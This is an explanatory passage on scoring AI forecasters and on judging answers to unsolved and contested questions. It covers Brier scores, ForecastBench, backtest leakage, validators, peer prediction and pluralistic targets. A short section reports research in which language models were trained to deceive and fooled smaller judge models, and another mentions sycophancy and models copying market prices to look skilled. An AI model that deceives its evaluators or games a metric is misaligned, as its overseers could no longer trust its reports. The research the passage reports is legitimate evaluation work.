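Easy questions also have little influence on an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions about fair coins and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these rates averages 0.149. Perfectly predicting whether each rare event will happen would improve the average to 0.125, while moderately improving the score on the coin questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, would improve it to 0.099. If the rare events are disasters, the average may therefore favour the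 less useful forecaster.

The simplest remedy is to give every forecaster the same questions on the same day. Comparing scores with a baseline also makes them easier to interpret. The *Brier skill score* is calculated by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from one. If the baseline forecasts are the true chances, the coin forecaster gets 0 and the 85% forecaster gets −0.21, which ranks them correctly. Nobody knows the true chances of real events, so researchers use historical frequencies as the baseline, or prices from *prediction markets*, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

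AI models released a year apart can't answer the same unresolved questions, but researchers can still compare them by estimating each question's difficulty and subtracting it from the Brier score. If forecasters who answered two questions typically scored 0.05 worse on the first, the first counts as 0.05 harder. This method requires enough forecasters with questions in common, and it assumes that each question is about equally hard for everyone.

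### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers. It issues new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the other half from Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which records conflicts and protests. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives an example of each kind: whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record a month later.

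The benchmark compares models with two human groups, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered 200 questions in July 2024, and the benchmark uses each group's median forecast. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model at the time. Bastani and colleagues report that by autumn 2025 several models had overtaken the public, and the best had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

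In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent news. A test found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. In preliminary results on automatically generated questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

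These p-values do not prove that the accuracies are equal, and the institute warns that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that AI developers now know how the benchmark generates its questions, while the superforecasters were seeing the questions for the first time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

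Another difficulty is that forecasters can see a recent market price for each question taken from a forecasting site. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the price. The benchmark converts the adjusted Brier score $B$ into an index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price.

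Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the newer price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters did before the correction. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

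The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the newer questions used to set the scale were harder. Another problem is that the index for a single question is based on the absolute error $|p-y|$, which rewards exaggeration, as in the urn example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* at first described the index as strictly proper and later corrected this. This flaw doesn't affect the rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

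### A direct contest between people and bots

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series, AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions during the same season. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines the forecasts within each team and compares the combined forecasts.

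In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The professionals finished only 1.25 points per question ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points for the next season (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead had been 20 points.

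This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because current human forecasters answered the same questions as the bots. But the confidence interval is consistent with a modest difference in either direction. Human professionals also still took the top four individual places in the summer. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

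### Why tests on past events can mislead

A live test can take months or years. Researchers who want faster results use *backtesting*, which means asking a model about past events while trying to limit it to information from before they happened. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways information about the outcomes can still reach the model.

The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024. If "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" is among them, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way, without forecasting. Researchers can avoid this problem by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions written from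 later news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers rarely report that an event did not happen.

Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024. One page, supposedly from January, mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can give clues. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Filtering out pages with later information doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may also remove pages that would have misled a real forecaster.

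A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff, the date when it is supposed to end. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting. A later cutoff can help even when the training data doesn't include the outcomes. FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, says that in its own backtest, newer models may search more effectively because they were trained on more of the recent news.

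Paleka and colleagues show that such leaks exist, so a high score in a backtest is weaker evidence of skill than the same score in a live test. However, they have no proof that the leaks raised the published scores.

Questions in live tests can still be correlated. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether policies will be adopted after an election between two equally likely winners. Each policy has an 80% chance if the first candidate wins and a 20% chance if the second wins. An honest forecaster reports 50% for every policy and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and reports 80%. The gambler's expected score is 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 if not. The average of 0.34 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler will probably beat the honest forecaster half of the time. If many systems compete and some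 gamble on each candidate, a gambler will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

### Disputed and annulled questions

Scoring a prediction requires deciding what happened, and that decision may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial decisions. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an AI search tool that determined the outcomes of automatically generated questions.

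Errors in recorded outcomes penalise confident forecasts. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening, and 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly whether or not the event happens. The chance that it is recorded as happening is then 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.961. A forecaster who reports 0.99 has a worse expected log score (0.191) than one who reports 0.961 (0.166). As with majority labels, forecasters get the best expected score by predicting what will be recorded rather than what will happen.

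Organisers can also annul a question, as Metaculus does when the question's wording turns out not to cover what happened. FutureEval leaves annulled questions out of its comparison between professionals and bots. Annulling a question avoids scoring forecasts against an arbitrary answer, but it can favour some forecasters over others. For example, if a company merges with another before a question about its sales resolves, annulling the question spares forecasters who never considered a merger from being penalised. Organisers can prevent some disputes by publishing the source and the rules for unusual cases in advance. For the rest, they can report the results both with and without the disputed questions.

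### Forecasts that resolve too late or never

Some of ForecastBench's questions won't resolve for ten years, and others never will. A *conditional forecast*, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election, has no outcome if the party loses. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and puts conditional forecasts first on a list of what remains to be tested.

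One partial solution is to check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions that probabilities must satisfy, including the four below, where $F(P)$ is the forecast for statement $P$.

| Check | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\text{not } P) = 1$ | 60% that a bill will pass, 55% that it won't |
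| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ mean the same | 60% that a bill will pass, 50% that it will be approved |
| Consequence | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | 10% for a human on Mars by 2030, 8% by 2040 |
| And/or | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \text{ or } Q) + F(P \text{ and } Q)$ | 30% for rain, 30% for wind, 70% for at least one, 10% for both |

A violation proves, before the outcome is known, that at least one forecast is wrong. In the first example, the forecasts add up to 115%. Lowering each by 7.5 percentage points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, improves the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes.

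Failing these consistency checks can reveal a bad forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies all four conditions. So does one who is certain that humans will reach Mars next year, as long as their other forecasts are consistent with that.

*Reciprocal scoring* provides a numerical target when there is no outcome to score against. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask forecasters to predict the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. For example, two groups might estimate the chance of a nuclear war this century, with each forecaster scored by how close they come to the other group's median. If that median is 10%, a prediction of 8% is off by two percentage points. This might encourage accuracy because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others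 to aim for the truth, each forecaster can best predict the others' answers by giving their own best estimate of the truth. Peer prediction similarly rewards people by comparing their answers with those of others.

In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as accurate as those from a proper scoring rule, and a control group did worse than either. This supports reciprocal scoring for such questions, but it doesn't show that the method works equally well for events a century away, where forecasters have had no feedback on similar predictions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose it for long-range scenarios because objective scores aren't available.

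The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that both groups may make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. If they had been predicting each other's medians on those subjects, they could have earned good scores for forecasts that were wrong in the same direction. The risk may be greater among AI systems, since many learn from the same texts, and copies of one model can predict each other's answers even if they can't predict the event.

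## How can answers be judged when the question is still unsolved?

An unsolved question may go unanswered for centuries, whereas a forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked by tomorrow evening. Until the answer is known, a proposed answer needs a *validator*, a person, model or program that checks it without an answer key. Checking is often easier than solving. For example, a sudoku that takes an hour to fill in takes a minute to check. But validators can miss errors, such as a gap in a long proof that experts overlook, or a nonexistent book cited in a convincing answer to a history question.

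### How UQ chose 500 questions from 3 million

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, took unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer each other's questions. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and filtered them in three stages:

- Fixed rules left 33,916 questions. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes by the standards of its site.
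- Language models left 7,685. One model attempted each question, and another judged both the question and the attempt. In three runs out of three, the judge had to find the question well defined, solvable in principle and objective. On average, it also had to give the attempt at most a 40% chance of being right, and experts at most a 70% chance of solving the question.
- Human reviewers chose the final 500, of which 395 come from science and mathematics sites.

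The judge's three yes-or-no criteria are meant to exclude ill-posed, unknowable and contested questions, but *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) still lists ambiguous questions among UQ's practical problems. An unanswered question also isn't necessarily unsolved, because somebody may have published the answer elsewhere.

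The model stage's filter removed every question on which the judge estimated a high share of correct attempts. The overall estimate therefore had to fall, so its drop from 51% to 14% is weaker evidence than it seems that the stage selected harder questions.

### Is checking really easier for a model?

To measure how accurate its validators were, the UQ team replaced unsolved questions with 500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which have known answers, and hid those answers from the validators. As models became more capable, their accuracy at checking answers rose faster than their accuracy at answering questions. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged 65% of other models' answers correctly.

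Those two percentages are not directly comparable. Checking is a yes-or-no task, so a coin toss would be right half the time. Most answers to such hard questions are wrong, and the published figures imply that about 65 of these 500 were correct. A program that rejects every answer would therefore be right most of the time. The next table lists such a program alongside four of the validators.

| Validator | Accuracy | Share of correct answers it passes | Share of passed answers that are correct |
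|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 78.5% | 20.7% |
| o3, three-stage check | 81.7% | 34.4% | 31.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three-stage check, both must agree | 85.4% | 24.6% | 40.0% |
| Rejects everything | 87.0% | 0% | none passed |

The three-stage check tests whether the answer fits the question, whether its facts and logic are sound, and whether it is correct and complete. An answer must pass each stage several times. The strictest version passed 40 answers, 16 of them correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. With five rounds instead of three, o3 passed fewer correct answers, and a smaller share of the answers it passed were correct.

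Simple validators also scored answers from the same or related models too highly. Gemini overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated each other's. The three-stage o3 check largely removed this bias. Each of four answering models ranked first under at least one validator, so Nie, Liu and colleagues warn against ranking models by validator results alone.

On UQ itself, 15% of the answers from o3 Pro, the best model in the original study, passed the validator. Across all the models, answers to 144 questions passed. Experts or the people who asked the questions were able to check 91 of them, and only ten were correct. Many of the others cited references that did not exist, which the validator did not detect.

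In mid-2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten questions as solved by models. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 of 500, but none of its answers had been confirmed, while o3 Pro had four confirmed answers. Some of the 88 may be correct, since people have checked only some of the answers. The site's list also stops at models from 2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

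### Why most of the answers that pass can be wrong

Suppose a model answers 500 unsolved questions and gets ten right, and a validator passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. That validator would be far better than any in the table. On average it would pass 9.5 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the answers it passed would be correct.

In general, if a share $b$ of the answers is correct, and the validator passes a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then

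$$\text{share of passed answers that are correct} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

When correct answers are rare, the chance that a passing answer is correct depends mostly on $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass. Passing every correct answer instead of 95% would raise that chance only from 16% to 17%. Passing 1% of the wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it from 16% to 66%.

The result also depends on the model that wrote the answers. If 100 of the 500 were correct, the same validator would pass 95 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so 70% of the answers it passed would be correct. A validator's record on a substitute exam therefore doesn't carry over to questions on which models do worse. This may partly explain why 31% of the answers that o3's check passed on the exam were correct, compared with 11% of those that people checked on UQ. The calculation also assumes that $f$ stays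 the same, but a stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Combining validators reduces $f$ only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If two validators each pass 10% of wrong answers independently, only 1% will pass both. If they pass the same wrong answers, 10% will still get through.

### Rejecting wrong solutions without losing valid ones

A validator that rejects three quarters of valid proofs is unsuitable for a team hoping to find a rare one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore first sets a limit on the share of valid solutions that a validator may reject, such as 5%. The validator's score is the share of wrong solutions it rejects within that limit, and experts read the solutions it doesn't reject.

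The OSVerify method separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One model reads the solution as a whole, then its parts, and lists everything that might be wrong. The model then gets a separate prompt for each suspected error and judges 16 times whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "yes" judgments for any suspected error, because one fatal error is enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that a model can judge a specific objection more easily than a whole proof.

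The table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected when at most 5% of valid ones are wrongly rejected. "Voting" means asking one judge 16 times and counting the rejections. Putnam100 contains solutions to university competition problems, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that experts marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
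|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, single judge | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The zeros arise because a single judge gives one verdict per solution, rejects more than 5% of the valid ones, and has no setting to make it more lenient. The only way to stay within the 5% limit is to ignore its verdicts and accept every solution, including the wrong ones. A single judge can still find errors, since with a limit of 10%, the single gpt-oss-120b judge rejects 43.3% of wrong solutions on FirstProof-Eval.

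Suppose 2% of solutions are valid, as in the example of ten among 500. Without screening, experts would read 50 solutions for each valid one. At the gpt-oss-120b rates for FirstProof-Eval, they would read about 34 with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained version. The trained version would therefore cut their reading by about 60%, but about 19 of every 20 solutions they read would still be invalid.

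The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the validator. They also chose each method's cut-off using the same solutions they tested the method on. In real use, the cut-off would have to come from other solutions, so more than 5% of valid solutions could be lost.

Nie, Ye and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems in mathematics. Experts confirmed that it found a real mistake in every one, but the main conclusions all held after revision. A validator that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have discarded 11 sound results, so the confirming step assesses how serious an error is.

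### Checking by program

Some unsolved problems ask for an object that a program can test. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody had found such a grid until a team of three people and Claude reported one in August 2026.

This problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which every problem comes with its own checking program. Such a program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists, so if the object doesn't exist, no answer can pass. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this sense. With 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20, so a model's failure on any one problem is weak evidence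 about its ability.

The programs can also be wrong. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems, one about surfaces with many singular points and one about knots, because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It later removed another problem because the required counterexample might be too large for the program to check. Epoch AI tests its programs on variants of each problem with known solutions, but a solution to the real problem may take an unexpected form.

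An answer can also pass the check without being proven correct. HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, has 113 mostly unsolved problems, many of which ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. A formula passes if it matches up to 20 digits. To discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits, the question includes at most five of them, and a language model screens out forbidden shortcuts. A match is strong evidence, but the formula remains a conjecture until someone proves it. Models have produced six new results on the benchmark so far, three each from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

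### Formal proofs of a conjecture or its negation

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) is a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, written in Lean. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or proves that it is false, so a task isn't impossible just because its conjecture is false. A task can still be impossible if the conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms, which means that the axioms imply neither the conjecture nor its negation.

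Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures (30%) with a budget of $50 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 with a budget of $200 each. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

Success rates are much lower on better-known problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 of the most interesting and difficult open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them with $300 per problem, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by someone by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers that month.

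A fixed list of problems shows the failures as well as the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's release did include a denominator, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report as about 4,000 problems attempted. They also report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved, which is about 6% of all those attempted.

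Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A mistranslated conjecture may be trivially true. Partly for this reason, Adamczewski chose integer sequences, whose statements need few complicated definitions. In OpenAI's release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

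Requiring a formal proof also tests whether a model can formalize its solution. An OpenAI model's solution to one Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Under this requirement, a model that finds the 18-page solution but can't produce the Lean version scores zero.

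### Expert referees and model graders

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses referees to judge answers, much as a journal does. Mathematicians have already solved its problems but not published the solutions, so each problem is known to have an answer of moderate length, and no model can have seen it. The referees read whole arguments, so the same procedure would work for a problem that nobody has solved.

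For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited about 30 referees to grade 39 solutions that four AI systems wrote to ten problems. Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without having the correction checked.

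Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this count combines the successes of all four systems, so it is not a 70% score for any one of them. The referees often found that solutions explained the routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A grader who checks only the detailed steps would miss these errors.

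In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Wrong solutions could now score as low as −1, so a system could do better by submitting nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems unanswered and got three right. Grading at most 50 solutions still took 30 experts two days, so a benchmark with thousands of attempts is not feasible at that rate.

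Model graders remove that limit. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and four models graded every solution. The table shows how many problems each grader counted as solved.

| Solver | Graded by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graded by Kimi K3 | Graded by GLM-5.3 | Graded by Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
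| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra comes first under every grader, with an average of 14.0%, but the order below it varies by grader. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both OpenAI models higher marks than any other grader did, and gave all five other models lower marks. This looks like the family bias in the UQ study. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at finding mistakes and the OpenAI solutions contain fewer of them. Without reference solutions, the table can't show which explanation is right.

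Grading an answer repeatedly with the same model can show that the model's grades are consistent, but not that they are correct. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, two models each graded the submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The study chose Astra as its judge, but also compared Astra's verdicts with experts' criticisms to check for consistent errors.

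Each approach to checking leaves out different questions:

| Approach | Recent result | Questions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Custom program (FrontierMath: Open Problems) | A Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Any that need a general proof, or a proof that an object doesn't exist |
| Formal proof (OEIS Open, FrontierMath Erdős) | 44% of 100 little-studied conjectures; 2 of 68 notable ones in the first test | Any that are hard to state in Lean, including nearly everything outside mathematics |
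| Expert referees (First Proof) | 9 of 10 problems for the best system | Any with very long solutions or too few available experts |
| Model graders (OpenProblemBench) | 14.0% of 82 problems for the best model, on average | Any whose solutions have no clear steps to check |

The percentages can't be compared, because the problems differ far more in difficulty than the models do in ability. Many of UQ's questions about history or fiction don't suit checking by programs or formal proofs. The person who asked may be the best validator when the question is, for example, which science-fiction novel they half remember.

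### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others will say, without checking the answer itself. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for coming close to another group's median, whereas in peer prediction an answer that everyone expected earns little because it adds little information.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability that participant $t$ will give the answer $A_t$, first without any help and then after seeing the answer $A_s$ from participant $s$. The score of participant $s$ is the improvement:

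$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two participants are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The predictor starts at 0.5, so agreement scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 and disagreement scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446. An honest participant averages 0.066, one who answers at random averages −0.069, and one who always states the opposite of what they believe averages −0.205.

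The method guarantees that honesty is a participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest. This guarantee requires all participants and predictors to start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that it still holds for approximate honesty when those beliefs differ, if the groups are large and drawn from the same varied population. Honest answers can still be false, because participants report what they believe. Honesty also isn't the only stable outcome. If both participants in the example always say the opposite of what they believe, they still agree 68% of the time and get the same scores as when they are honest.

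In tests with models from 0.135 to 405 billion parameters, peer prediction resisted deception better than model judges did when the judge was much smaller than the models it assessed. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Retraining with peer prediction also restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even when the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. The researchers needed questions with known answers to measure that recovery, so the results are better evidence that the method works against deliberate falsehoods than that it works on questions nobody can answer.

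The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is the geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% to agree. The other 40% say Canberra but know that the mistake is common, so they expect only 30% to agree. The average predicted share for Canberra is 15.5%, so its score is ln(0.40/0.155) = 0.95. Sydney's average predicted share is 81.4%, so its score is ln(0.60/0.814) = −0.31. The correct answer scores higher even though most people got it wrong, because those who knew it also knew that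 the mistake was common.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train language models not to simply tell users what they want to hear. It notes, from Prelec's work, that the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. The second condition is a particular concern with language models because different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. The guarantee also needs a large number of respondents, and how large depends on their beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know.

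Both methods fail when the respondents share an error. If everyone says Sydney and expects everyone else to say Sydney, the actual and predicted shares are equal, the score is zero, and the data contain no evidence for Canberra. Peer prediction can even reward the error. Suppose all the participants are models that repeat answers learned from the same source, which is right 60% of the time. Each answer then predicts the others perfectly and earns ln 2 = 0.693, about ten times the score of the independent participants who were right 80% of the time.

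## How should answers to contested questions be scored?

Peer prediction and the truth serum are designed to recover a true answer from many opinions, but a contested question may not have one. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre, for example, depends partly on values, so benchmark designers have to decide which parts of an answer they can mark.

### Which parts of an answer can be right or wrong?

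Suppose a model replies, "Yes. Nitrogen dioxide levels fell after similar bans elsewhere, delivery vans don't count as cars, and cleaner air is worth longer journeys." Each reason is open to a different kind of disagreement.

| Claim | People may disagree about | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide levels fell after similar bans | Facts | Whether measurements support the claim |
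| Delivery vans don't count as cars | Interpretation | Whether the answer says which meaning it uses |
| Cleaner air is worth longer journeys | Values | Whether the answer presents this as a judgement that others may reject |

Only the first claim can be marked right or wrong. The "yes" depends on all three claims, so a grader can't mark it right or wrong even after checking the measurements. Some factual claims are also uncertain. If the answer predicts what a ban would do to shop revenues, it should give a probability, which a benchmark can score like any other forecast.

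An influential definition of a reasonable answer does not separate facts from values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. By the second condition, "Sydney" would be a reasonable answer to the question about Australia's capital if 30% of people believed it. The paper allows further restrictions on what counts as reasonable, but the example shows why a benchmark should check factual claims separately before it counts opinions.

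### One question under different targets

Researchers have proposed four targets for contested questions: the majority view, the distribution of views in a named population, coverage of all reasonable positions, and equal treatment of opposed requests. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an invented example of a city considering expanding its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

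The table shows scores for three imaginary models on this question. Distance is the total variation distance between the model's choices and the residents'. Coverage is the average share of the three positions that a single response presents, and weighted coverage weights each position by its share of supporters.

| Model | Agrees with majority view | Distance from residents | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
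|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends a broad expansion | 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Recommends one option at random, in the residents' proportions | 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Explains all three options and recommends none | No score | No score | 1 | 1 |

The first model scores perfectly against the majority view, but its answers are far from the distribution of opinion. The second matches the distribution exactly, but each user hears only one position, and a fifth of users hear that nothing should change. The third tells every user about all the options, but it can't be scored against the first two targets because it never chooses an option.

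Measuring equal treatment requires a different test, such as asking each model for one essay in favour of the expansion and one against. Any of the three models could pass or fail, because the table does not measure how well they argue on request.

### The majority view

A majority target takes little effort to use, and it suits systems that have to act, such as a content filter that must either remove a comment or leave it up. But as in the earlier 70/30 example, this target can reward a model for exaggerating how much people agree.

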